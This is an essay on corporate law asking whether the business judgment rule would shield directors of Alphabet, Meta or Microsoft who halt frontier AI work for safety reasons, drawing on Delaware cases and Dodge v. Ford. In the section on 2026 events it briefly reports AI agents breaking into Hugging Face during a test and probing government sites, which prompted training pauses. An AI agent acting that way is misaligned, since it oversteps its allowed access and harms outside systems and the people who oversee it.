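# Would the business judgment rule protect directors of Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft who halt frontier AI work for safety reasons?

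## What would a board be deciding, and why might shareholders sue?

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on data centres and chips, much of it for artificial intelligence. Part of that money goes toward building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers think these models could become dangerous on a very large scale, and a board that came to agree might decide to halt the work. Stopping could cost shareholders a great deal of money, and shareholders who lose money sometimes sue the directors.

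The outcome of such a suit would depend mostly on the business judgment rule, the presumption in American corporate law that directors made an informed decision in good faith and honestly believed it served the company. No court has ruled on a decision to halt frontier AI work for safety reasons, so any prediction has to be inferred from disputes about other businesses, including a car maker and a baseball club. The law of the state where a company is incorporated applies, wherever its offices are. Alphabet and Meta have been Delaware corporations, while Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. Most of the case law comes from Delaware.

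### Boards, shareholders and their duties to each other

Shareholders elect a company's board, which often has about a dozen members at a large company. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and can overrule management. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law provides that a company's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders can elect different directors, vote on a merger or sell their stock, but they ordinarily cannot vote to restart a training run that the board has stopped.

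Outside investors at Alphabet and Meta have little practical power even to replace the board, because the founders hold stock with ten votes a share and so control most votes. From January 2027, Meta will also have a class of non-voting stock, which it will distribute as a dividend and can later use to raise capital or pay for acquisitions, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations* (2026). Issuing these shares will not reduce Mark Zuckerberg's voting control.

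Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and Delaware courts find a breach only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. A director who sells the company a building at an inflated price breaches this duty. So does a director who acts in bad faith, which means acting for a purpose other than the company's interest or consciously disregarding a duty. A safety halt fits the loyalty cases awkwardly because the directors might gain nothing for themselves, yet a shareholder could still complain that they had served someone other than the company.

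Shareholders who think directors have breached these duties usually bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors. Any damages go to the company, so the shareholder benefits only through the value of the stock. In a securities class action, by contrast, investors claim under federal law that the company misled them and that they overpaid for their stock as a result. A board that announced a halt openly and explained its true reasons would give investors little basis for a securities claim, but it would still be exposed to a derivative suit for breach of duty.

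### Four forms of halt

"Halting" could mean anything from a late product to the end of a business line. In order of severity, a board might choose among these:

1. Delaying a release. The model exists, and the company holds it back for more testing or security work.
2. Pausing a training run. The company stops the computation that produces a new model, for weeks or months, and means to resume.
3. Ending frontier development. The company gives up building the most capable models but goes on selling AI products, based on its existing models or on other companies'.
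4. Leaving AI altogether. The products go too.

Capital expenditure, which is spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment, most clearly shows the money at stake. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) put Alphabet's at $51.4 billion for July to September 2026, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reported that the company expects a significant rise in 2027. Meta (2026) reported $34.9 billion for the same months. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter covered by its *FY27 Q1* release, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

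| July–September 2026 | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $64.6bn | $92.3bn |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4bn | $34.9bn | $45.2bn |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 49% |
| Free cash flow (cash from operations less capital expenditure) | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn | $18.6bn |
| Capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 | $195–205bn | $135–145bn | $175bn |

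The forecasts total more than $500 billion in a single year. They do not separate frontier work from the rest, and a clean separation may not be possible, since a data centre can train a new model one month and answer customers' queries the next.

A delayed release costs the least. The company loses some months of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, reached 10.9 million downloads within 40 days of its launch in September 2026, and an earlier launch would presumably have brought in those users sooner. But Meta's revenue grew 26 percent in a quarter even though Muse was not on sale for most of it. Companies delay products for many reasons, and a court would be unlikely to treat this delay as unusual.

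Pausing a training run leaves expensive chips without their intended work, and they lose value whether they run or not. The company can reduce that loss if it uses the chips to serve paying customers. One analyst quoted by CNA said demand for Microsoft's services still exceeds supply, which suggests that Microsoft could do this. A rival that keeps training may also gain a lead, and nobody outside the company can put a price on the lost time.

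Ending frontier development would affect the three companies differently. Microsoft looks best placed to absorb the loss. Azure, its cloud computing business, took in $33.2 billion in the quarter to June, and much of what Azure rents out would keep its value whoever built the models. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent already lets users switch between models. The company also owns stakes in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Anthropic stake alone brought a gain of $3.2 billion that quarter, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%* (2026). If Microsoft stopped frontier work and those two companies continued, it would still share in the proceeds.

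Alphabet's exposure is larger. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating income reached $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Management credited business AI services, the general cloud platform and sales of Google's own AI chips. The chip and rented computing businesses could survive without a new Gemini, Google's family of models, but the AI services would become outdated. Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). That is about two years of revenue at the current rate. Frontier training presumably accounts for only part of it, but a board that gave up frontier work would have to find another use for that part or pay to get out of it.

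Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it called its "first frontier model", in the same quarter, so a halt would stop work it has barely begun. Meta's income comes mainly from advertising, where AI already helps choose which ads people see, and that use does not obviously need the most capable models. If the board halted the work, a shareholder could fairly ask what the year's $135–145 billion in spending had been for.

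Leaving AI altogether is the extreme case, and no board is likely to choose it. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant and $677 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers. Not all of that revenue is for AI, but a company that withdrew its AI products would break contracts as well as lose sales. At Alphabet, withdrawal would hurt the search engine, which brings in half of the company's revenue. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, attributes the growth in search queries to AI.

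Some halts might not lower the share price. Alphabet's stock fell 8 to 11 percent in after-hours trading on 28 October, depending on when the reporter looked, after results that included a second straight quarter of negative free cash flow. Losses on its SpaceX holding also hurt profits that quarter, so AI spending was not the only cause. Still, CNA described investors as increasingly wary of spending on borrowed money, and some of them might welcome a pause that saved cash. Shareholders would have a stronger complaint about a longer, more complete halt, because the forgone profits would then outgrow the savings.

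### What companies did in 2026

The closest example at a listed company is Meta's delay of Muse. On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had held Muse back for several months. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company had used the time for safety tests and security reviews. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reprinted in full, Zuckerberg gave commercial reasons alongside the moral one. He argued that people won't use AI agents that ignore their wishes, and that a lab whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". He called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us".

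As a precedent this is thin. Muse is a consumer assistant, and Meta sells it alongside Muse Wonder, its frontier model, so what Zuckerberg described was a late product launch; he did not mention stopping any training. He also called the delay part of Meta's "day-to-day work", which sounds like a decision of management and not of the board. (Delaware holds a company's officers to the same duties as its directors, so the legal question would be similar.)

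At Microsoft, chief executive Satya Nadella backed "deliberate pacing" in the same month. The company's capital expenditure then came in about $5 billion below its own forecast, but Jonathan Neilson, who runs investor relations, blamed late deliveries from suppliers and said the underlying plans had not changed.

The actual pauses in training happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had publicly traded stock at the time. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Anthropic wrote the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable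 models again after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Both companies meant these pauses to be temporary, and neither gave up frontier development.

More AI companies have since gone public. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, did so in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November with a record offering of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's next pause will therefore come while its shares are publicly traded, although anyone who has bought them since that promise had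 fair warning.

### The lawsuits so far

By December 2026, no shareholder was known to have sued over any of these delays or pauses. Investors often sued AI companies for other reasons, usually claiming that a company had exaggerated its AI or hidden what the AI was costing. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks such cases, counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026.

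Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, reported a derivative suit in California which alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings about unlawful training of models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The complaint is about continuing this work. A suit in Washington federal court accuses Microsoft's leaders of praising their AI products while the company broke copyright law and fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. A halt would also make a company fall behind, but the alleged wrong is what Microsoft told investors, not the pace of its work.

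Subscribers and advocacy groups have sued over the pace of AI, but not as shareholders. In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the antitrust laws, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so their complaint would not cover a board acting alone. In November, advocacy groups asked a California judge to make five AI companies stop developing new models, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). If the groups won, the companies would be stopping under a court order, so shareholders would have no board decision to challenge.

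A shareholder who sued over a voluntary halt would probably argue that the company had spent enormous sums to compete and then thrown its position away, and that the world was hardly safer because its rivals went on building. The shareholder would say the directors had therefore given up shareholders' money for the sake of the public or their own consciences, which is not what shareholders elected them to do. The directors would answer that a dangerous product is bad business, much as Zuckerberg did in his post. Both sides would be asking the judge to weigh the dangers of AI against its profits, and the judge might well decline. The legal question is therefore whether a court would judge the wisdom of a halt at all.

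## How does the business judgment rule treat a decision to stop?

A Delaware court would begin by presuming that the directors had decided properly. The usual wording of that presumption comes from *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), in which the Delaware Supreme Court said courts presume that directors making a business decision acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving "the best interests of the company". The opinion mainly concerned when a shareholder may sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board. The court has since replaced *Aronson*'s test for that question but kept the presumption.

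A shareholder who challenges a halt must therefore produce evidence against the directors before they have to defend it. H2O's *Aronson v. Lewis*, a note in an open-access casebook for law students, traces the presumption to the board's power to manage under section 141(a). According to the note, courts leave even bad decisions in place without such evidence.

The evidence must also implicate a majority of the directors. In 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, ruled that a chief executive dismissed by the Market Basket supermarket chain's three outside directors could displace the presumption only by proving that at least two of them were conflicted, careless or acting in bad faith. By the same reasoning, a shareholder challenging a board of eleven would have to prove this of at least six directors.

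If the shareholder succeeds, the court applies entire fairness, its strictest standard, and the directors must prove that both process and price were fair. If the shareholder fails, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning "one logical approach to advancing the corporation's objectives". One Delaware judge has called this "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". Delaware law expects more of directors than its courts enforce, so a board could handle a halt rather badly and still win.

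### Was there a decision?

The presumption covers business decisions, so a court must first find that the board made one. A board that debates a training run and votes to pause it has plainly made a decision, and so has a board that considers a proposal to restart and leaves the pause in place. Under *Aronson*, the rule does not protect directors who have abdicated their role or failed to act without ever deciding to, but a deliberate decision to refrain from acting can be a valid business judgment. If directors never noticed an option, a court would instead ask whether they had neglected their duty of oversight.

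Shareholders of the shoe company Skechers sued, alleging that its board had failed to control executives' use of company aircraft. Lajoux (2024) reports in *Latest Delaware Decisions Reveal the Limits of the Business Judgment Rule* that the court dismissed the suit because the rule covers a board's response to a warning sign, "including a decision not to act".

*Rostov v. Alcon Research*, decided in June 2026, is the closest recent case to a board abandoning a project. Aurion Biotech, which is developing a cell therapy for the cornea, had prepared to list on the stock market. A committee of its board postponed the listing on 6 February 2025. Eight days later Alcon, an eye-care company that had gone to court to stop the listing, bought a controlling stake in Aurion. David Rostov, a co-founder of Aurion, brought a $700 million derivative suit (Reed Smith, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses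 $700 Million Derivative Suit*). He argued, among other things, that the directors' refusal to go ahead with the listing was "conscious inaction" and a breach of duty.

In *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed all six claims before trial. Rostov could not name any decision on which the board had deadlocked, had not alleged facts about each director separately, and had assumed that listing was "the best and only path forward". McCormick wrote that a shareholder's disagreement with the board does not by itself rebut the presumption.

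Alphabet's or Meta's directors would cite this order, but it doesn't address all their problems. Rostov accepted that the committee was independent and did not attack its process, so McCormick did not have to consider how well a board must prepare. Aurion could not have relaunched the listing for months anyway, because it lacked audited accounts. A postponed listing is also much more like a delayed release or a paused training run than an end to frontier development. Still, a shareholder suing over a halt would be tempted to argue, much as Rostov did, that the profitable course was so obviously right that only disloyal directors could refuse it.

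*Rostov* did not involve AI. An academic paper, *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats a company's choice not to deploy AI as part of the board's ordinary work on strategy, just like a choice to deploy it. But the paper compares several common-law countries and expressly excludes companies that build frontier models, so it supports the point only by analogy.

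### How much must the directors know?

Directors lose the presumption if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. The standard example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware Supreme Court decision.

Jerome Van Gorkom, chairman and chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, settled on a price of $55 a share after consulting one colleague. In September 1980 he proposed it to the takeover investor Jay Pritzker, who agreed and demanded an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day, told almost nobody its purpose and did not invite the company's investment bank. All but two of the senior managers opposed the sale. The directors heard a twenty-minute talk, received the merger agreement too late to study it and never learned that Van Gorkom had proposed the price himself. They approved the sale after two hours. The court held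 that this was not an informed business judgment. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review note, reports that the court held the directors personally liable for gross negligence.

These directors were familiar with the business. They received regular, detailed reports, and four of the five outside directors were chief executives. But they lacked information about the decision in front of them. Microsoft's directors may know a great deal about AI in general, but that would not make up for failing to ask about the particular model whose training they were stopping.

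No court has said what a board should read before it pauses a training run. Going by what the Trans Union board lacked, the directors would want the test results or incident reports that raised the alarm, and the safety team's account of how sure it is. They would also want to hear from managers who think the run should continue. They would need estimates of the cost of idle chips, lost months and any contracts that depend on the new model. They should also have compared the pause with milder measures, such as tighter containment, or finishing the run and keeping the model inside the company. A review date and conditions for restarting would help show that they had considered what would happen after the vote.

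Directors need not test the model themselves. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within their competence. A board could therefore rely on its own safety researchers or on an outside testing laboratory. The competence condition matters because a safety researcher can explain how a model behaved in a test but probably cannot estimate what six months' delay would cost Google Cloud, so the directors would need the finance department's work as well. If management had picked an outside expert because she already favoured a halt, a shareholder would question whether the company had chosen her with reasonable care.

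*Van Gorkom* can make the burden on directors sound heavier than it is today. The Market Basket case suggests a lighter one, and although it concerns a grocery chain, its facts somewhat resemble a safety decision. According to Vice Chancellor Laster's opinion in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), Arthur T. Demoulas ran the chain profitably for nearly two decades while resisting board supervision. When an earlier board dismissed him in 2014, employees walked out, customers stayed away and the company nearly went bankrupt. In spring 2025 the three outside directors heard rumours from two sources that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They suspended him and several of his allies, hired a law firm to investigate, and dismissed him in September after the investigation and a failed mediation.

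Demoulas objected that the directors had acted on hearsay and should have investigated first. Laster rejected both points. He wrote that the rules of evidence do not apply in business settings, and that how much information a board should gather is itself a business judgment, because gathering more takes time and money. According to a commentary on the case on Mondaq, a legal articles website, boards may act on credible risks without waiting for the harm to happen.

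Suspending a chief executive during an investigation is quite like pausing a training run for further tests, and warning signs from an AI laboratory's own tests would often be better evidence than rumours of a walkout. The recent Delaware ruling on Market Basket would therefore support a board that stopped first and investigated afterwards, provided it did investigate. But the Market Basket directors' suspicions had been building for months, and they had the events of 2014 to go on, whereas some of the dangers that worry AI researchers have never occurred. A pause is also easy to undo. If directors instead ended frontier development permanently on evidence as thin as two rumours, I would expect a court to look much harder at whether they had been grossly negligent, though the formal test would be the same.

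Directors can follow an even shorter process in an emergency. In *Van Gorkom* the majority noted that no crisis had forced the directors to hurry; the buyer had set the only deadline. If AI agents escaped their test environment during a run, a board could reasonably stop the run within hours, based on a telephone briefing, and estimate the cost the following week.

The directors must still hold a proper meeting. Under the cases that Laster reviewed, a court can undo what directors do at a special meeting if one of them did not receive the notice that the bylaws require. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* adds that a court may also undo it if someone lied to a director about the meeting or misled him with half-truths. A chair therefore cannot leave a director off the call because she expects him to oppose the halt. The Market Basket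 board did keep an ally of Demoulas out of its discussions, but it formed a committee with the full board's powers to do so, and it had reason to think that he would pass on what he heard. Laster accepted the five-month exclusion but warned that a longer one might give the director a good claim.

### Whose interests did they have in mind?

A conflict of interest is the usual way to lose the presumption. Lajoux reviewed 14 Delaware rulings from the first months of 2024 and found only three in which the court applied the rule. Many of the others involved controlling shareholders or sales of companies. A benefit creates a conflict only if it is material and other shareholders do not share it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the rule's protection for a company's move to Nevada because, on the facts alleged, the move brought no such benefit to the people who approved it (Morris James, 2026).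 A director who voted for a halt while holding a large private stake in a rival AI laboratory would be in a much worse position.

Bad faith is harder to define. The leading definition comes from a suit over the severance package, worth roughly $130 million, that Walt Disney gave Michael Ovitz when it dismissed him as president after about fourteen months. The directors won at trial. In its 2006 decision, the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors act in bad faith if they mean to harm the company or consciously disregard a duty they know they have. Gross negligence alone is not bad faith, which matters because most large companies' charters spare directors from damages for carelessness. The court's examples of bad faith included directors who intend to break the law and those who act for "a purpose other than that of advancing the best interests of the corporation".

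The idea is older than the definition, and Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* quotes an early Delaware decision, *Bodell v. General Gas & Electric*, in which the court treated improper motive, personal gain, arbitrary action and conscious disregard of the company's interests as fraud.

The answer depends on what the directors believed, which judges infer from conduct, documents and testimony. Laster drew on earlier cases to explain that the reason for disloyalty is irrelevant, so a director who sacrifices the company out of shame or pride is as disloyal as one who does it for money. That ought to worry a director who votes for a halt to ease her conscience while believing that it will damage the company. Whether a wish to protect the public is also an improper purpose is a harder question, but it does not arise for directors who honestly think that the halt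 is good for the company.

A shareholder's lawyers would search for emails suggesting that the directors had not acted for the company. A line such as "I know this is terrible for Alphabet, but someone has to do it" would be very damaging. Messages that are merely awkward are less dangerous. After the Market Basket directors dismissed Demoulas, one of his sisters thanked a director by text message and compared the campaign to the victories of the racehorse Secretariat. Laster still found that the directors had acted for the company, after hearing them testify and tracing their attempts to work with Demoulas over several years.

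A director's known views about AI would not disqualify him either. In an earlier case about Facebook, as Meta was then called, a shareholder argued that the Netflix founder Reed Hastings could not judge fairly because he favoured founders' control of their companies, but the court disagreed. A director may act on a belief that others dispute, so long as he has a rational basis for it and thinks acting on it will make the company more valuable in the long run. By analogy, a director who has publicly warned about dangerous AI could vote for a halt if he thought stopping was in the company's interest.

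### Could a halt be irrational, or waste?

With the presumption intact, only an irrational decision would fail. Demoulas argued that it was clearly in Market Basket's interests to keep him after sixteen years of exceptional results. Laster agreed that he was a good operator and that the directors had not removed him because of problems with the business. Yet performance was "not the only dimension of a CEO's job", and the directors could also consider his resistance to oversight, his poor relations with the shareholders, who would succeed him, and the chance of another ruinous boycott. One director had even worried about flattering press coverage, which helped the company in the short run but strengthened Demoulas for the fight ahead. Laster considered that kind of trade-off between present and future a choice for directors to make.

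On that reasoning, directors who pause a training run need one rational link between the pause and the company's long-term good. An obvious one is liability for harm, which Mark Zuckerberg gave as a reason when Meta delayed Muse. Others might be the theft of a dangerous model, a regulatory crackdown, or business customers refusing to buy a system they cannot trust. The directors do not have to prove that the danger was real.

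The analogy has limits. Market Basket is a family company with a handful of shareholders, and its directors were protecting the business from a threat to its survival. They also kept it running under another manager, and it was performing well by the time of the ruling. Directors who gave up frontier AI would be ending work that might have earned a great deal, so they would need a more convincing account of how the company would benefit, though they would hardly need one for a temporary pause.

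Waste is the last resort for a shareholder who cannot show a conflict, carelessness or bad faith. It means an exchange so one-sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received adequate value. A board that stops a training run has not exchanged anything, so the doctrine fits poorly, even if a shareholder might call the idle chips wasteful in the everyday sense. The doctrine could apply if the company paid suppliers to cancel contracts, but release from an expensive obligation is normally worth something. McCormick's order in *Rostov* quotes an earlier Delaware Supreme Court ruling in the Disney litigation, which held that without a conflict or fraud "mere disagreement" cannot support a claim for waste.

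### When the chief executive stops alone

Suppose a board spends three weeks deciding whether to stop. It reads the safety team's report, hears from the head of the cloud business, asks an outside laboratory to check the results, compares a pause with tighter containment, and records its reasons and a review date in the minutes. A shareholder would struggle to rebut the presumption on any of the grounds above. The law firm Goodwin, discussing the Market Basket ruling in *There's Only One Boss* (2026), remarks that good process often decides the outcome.

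Suppose the chief executive announces that the company is leaving frontier AI, and the directors learn this from the news. The board has made no decision, so it has no business judgment to protect. The chief executive might claim the rule's protection, but *Aronson* describes the rule as a presumption about directors. Under *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), officers owe the same duties as directors, but it is less settled whether they get the same deference, and legal scholars have argued both sides. Section 141(e), on reliance on experts, covers directors but not officers.

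Much would depend on what the board had delegated to the chief executive. Chief executives routinely decide how to use computers, so a two-week pause in one training run looks like day-to-day management, but abandoning a business that absorbs tens of billions of dollars a year does not. A chief executive who made that decision alone would resemble Demoulas, who once told his directors, "There's only one boss in the company." The board could overrule and dismiss him, and the business judgment rule would presumably protect its decision to do so. If the directors were instead properly briefed and adopted the halt as their own, they would be entitled to the rule's presumption. The worst course would be for them to let the announcement stand without discussing it.

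### Do the reasons for deference fit a refusal?

Courts and scholars have usually defended the rule on three grounds: judges are not business experts, hindsight makes bad luck look like bad judgment, and directors who fear lawsuits will take too few risks. The third ground fits a decision to halt least well. Chancellor William Allen gave the classic version of it in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996). Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each one to take promising gambles. A director receives only a small share of the gain if a gamble pays off, but could lose everything he owns if a court holds him liable for its failure. Deference offsets this bias toward caution. A shareholder could fairly object that courts should not use a protection meant to encourage risk-taking to shield a board that refuses a risk.

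I doubt that a Delaware court would accept this. The courts in the Skechers and Aurion cases did not ask whether the board had been bold or cautious, and a rule that protected directors only when they pressed ahead would push them toward projects they thought unwise. It is also not obvious that stopping is the timid choice, since a company that stops while its rivals continue takes the risk that their lead will matter, and its directors may be risking their reputations.

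The risk of hindsight bias is a stronger reason to defer to a halt than to most business decisions. A court could see the profits of the companies that carried on, but not a disaster that the halt prevented. Laster wrote of Market Basket that "we will never know if another path might have been better", and the same would be true of an abandoned model. According to Lajoux, Vice Chancellor Lori Will complained in a 2024 suit against the owner of Walgreens about shareholder claims "fueled by hindsight bias" that seek to make directors pay for ordinary business decisions.

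Directors' expertise is a weaker reason for courts to defer to them here. A judge cannot estimate the chance that a future model will escape its makers' control, but a board of retired executives may be no better at it. The board does have the authority to decide, because shareholders elect it to make such choices and can replace it if they dislike the results. Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta cannot do so, because founders control both companies.

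Some critics would rely on damages instead. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Directors' Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009) describes the dispute over whether directors without a conflict of interest should ever have to pay damages. Supporters think that damages in extreme cases deter misconduct. Opponents reply that courts cannot reliably tell extreme misconduct from routine negligence, and that capable people would refuse to serve as directors. A halt would make that distinction especially hard to draw, since investors and safety researchers might disagree about whether stopping or continuing was the extreme choice.

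## What did Dodge v. Ford, Shlensky v. Wrigley and eBay v. Newmark decide?

Directors who halted frontier AI work would probably say publicly that they feared for other people's safety. A shareholder's lawyer would respond by citing the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), which contains the most famous sentence in American law about companies and profit. The lawyer would also cite *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010), in which Chancellor William Chandler refused to let the controlling owners of Craigslist use a takeover defence to protect a business that deliberately earned less than it could. The directors' lawyers would cite *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), in which an Illinois court let the owner of a baseball team refuse to hold night games, allegedly because he thought baseball should be played in the daytime. Both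 sides would be quoting selectively, because much of what the judges said in these cases was not part of what they decided.

### Henry Ford's dividend

In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company sold 472,350 cars and made a profit of almost $60 million. It held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Its surplus, meaning its assets minus its debts and the face value of its stock, was about $112 million. Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the stock, and nobody could join the board without his agreement. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, early investors who by then were building their own cars, owned 10 percent.

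Between 1911 and 1915 Ford Motor Company paid $41 million in special dividends, on top of a regular $1.2 million a year. It then stopped the special dividends. Henry Ford said he was putting most of the profits back into the business to employ more men and "to spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". He also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold every car it made at the old price. The court later put the cost of that cut at $48 million or more for a single year. The company was also doubling its factory at Highland Park and planning a smelter on the River Rouge to make its own iron.

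The Dodges wrote to Ford in September 1916 asking for a special dividend of at least half the cash surplus, and sued in November. They asked the court to stop the expansion and make the company pay out at least three-quarters of its accumulated cash and nearly all its future earnings. The trial court granted most of this in December 1917. It ordered a dividend of $19,275,385.96, banned the smelter, froze the company's fixed assets at their existing size, and told Ford and two other directors to repay what the company had spent on the smelter since the suit began.

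Henry Ford was a poor witness. *Introduction to Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Kawaguchi, 2014) reprints parts of his cross-examination, in which the Dodges' lawyer asked what the company was organised for, if not for profits. Ford replied, "Organized to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned." He also complained that the company could not seem to keep its profits down, and said the new plant would be no fun if somebody else had already tried it.

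Ford's written answer to the complaint gives a very different account. It describes price cuts as a policy of eight or ten years' standing that had made the shareholders rich, and gives the "permanent good of the company" as the only reason for the latest one. Ford also told the *New York Times* that he could not harm the Dodges by $10 without harming himself by $58. The judges therefore had both a business justification and a philanthropic one for the same policy, each given in Ford's name.

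On appeal, the two sides agreed about the rule for dividends. Directors decide whether to pay them, and a court steps in only for fraud, misuse of the company's money, or a refusal so unreasonable that it breaches the good faith that directors owe to shareholders. Ford's lawyers also argued that the directors' motives were irrelevant as long as they stayed within their powers. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this. It said that a company may build a hospital for its employees, but that this differs from a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. In an often-quoted sentence, it wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It added that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it.

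The judges then gave Ford most of what he wanted. They lifted the ban on the smelter and the freeze on the company's assets, and threw out the order to repay the money. "The judges are not business experts," they wrote. They reasoned that plans must often look far ahead, that the company's record showed capable people were running it, and that Ford could raise the price of the car again at any time. They also noted that nobody had reduced his considerable salary. They were not convinced that the directors' alleged motives, so far as these showed in how the business was run, threatened the shareholders.

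In Dodge v. Ford, the court upheld the dividend. Paying for all of the board's plans at once, about $24.2 million, would still have left the company nearly $30 million in cash and bonds, and it was selling its cars for cash within days of making them. The court therefore reasoned that even if the expansion was entirely in the company's interest, the directors could afford a large dividend and had a duty to pay it. Shareholders received the $19.3 million in proportion to their holdings, so Henry Ford's share was about $11 million and the Dodges' about $1.9 million.

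The price cut is the Dodges' complaint that most resembles a halt, because Ford was choosing not to collect money that customers would have paid. The Dodges wanted the cut reversed, and argued in their brief that only an order to pay dividends could force the company to charge more. But the court listed prices, wages and working hours among the "infinite details of business" that it left to directors, and it did not reverse the $80 cut.

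Under *Dodge*, a board that stopped frontier work might be more exposed over the money it saved than over the decision to stop. If Alphabet ended frontier development, cut its capital expenditure by tens of billions of dollars a year and kept the cash while its founders said investors had already done well enough, a shareholder could demand a dividend much as the Dodges did. The board could avoid this by paying out some of the savings or finding another business use for them. The risk isn't immediate, since Alphabet and Meta both spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

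### Does the sentence about profit bind anyone?

*The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, by Rhee, treats the famous sentence in *Dodge* as dictum, a remark that the court did not need for its result and that later courts are free to ignore. Rhee describes the case as an ordinary dispute in which a majority owner kept money from a minority. He doubts that any competent modern court would overturn a business decision because a director wanted to pay workers better and expand. He also counted citations from 1919 to 2019 and found that the case never had much influence on judges. Law reviews cited it 1,145 times, mostly after 1980. Rhee argues that professors took up the sentence then because it suited a period in which economic policy favoured investors.

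Lynn Stout had made a similar argument in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008), and Rhee relies on her to read the case as one about minority shareholders. The structure of the opinion supports their reading. The judges let the expansion go ahead despite Ford's motives, and they calculated the dividend on the assumption that the expansion was good for the company. They could have reached both results without discussing the purpose of a company.

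Arguably, the sentence about profit was part of the court's reasoning in Dodge v. Ford. The rule on dividends required the Dodges to show more than a mistake, and the judges were clearly struck by Ford's belief that shareholders should be content with whatever he chose to give them. His attitude helps to explain why they called his refusal arbitrary. Rhee's citation count cannot settle this, because judges may share an idea without citing the case that made it famous. Rhee accepts that courts now embrace profit maximisation but disputes that American law always did.

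Jonathan Macey answered Stout in the same journal. Chandler later summarised Macey's article as saying that a board may do things that don't seem to raise profits directly if they have some plausible connection to a business purpose that ultimately benefits shareholders, but it may not benefit others at the shareholders' expense. This version of the rule is much more forgiving than the sentence in *Dodge* sounds, since directors can usually find a plausible connection.

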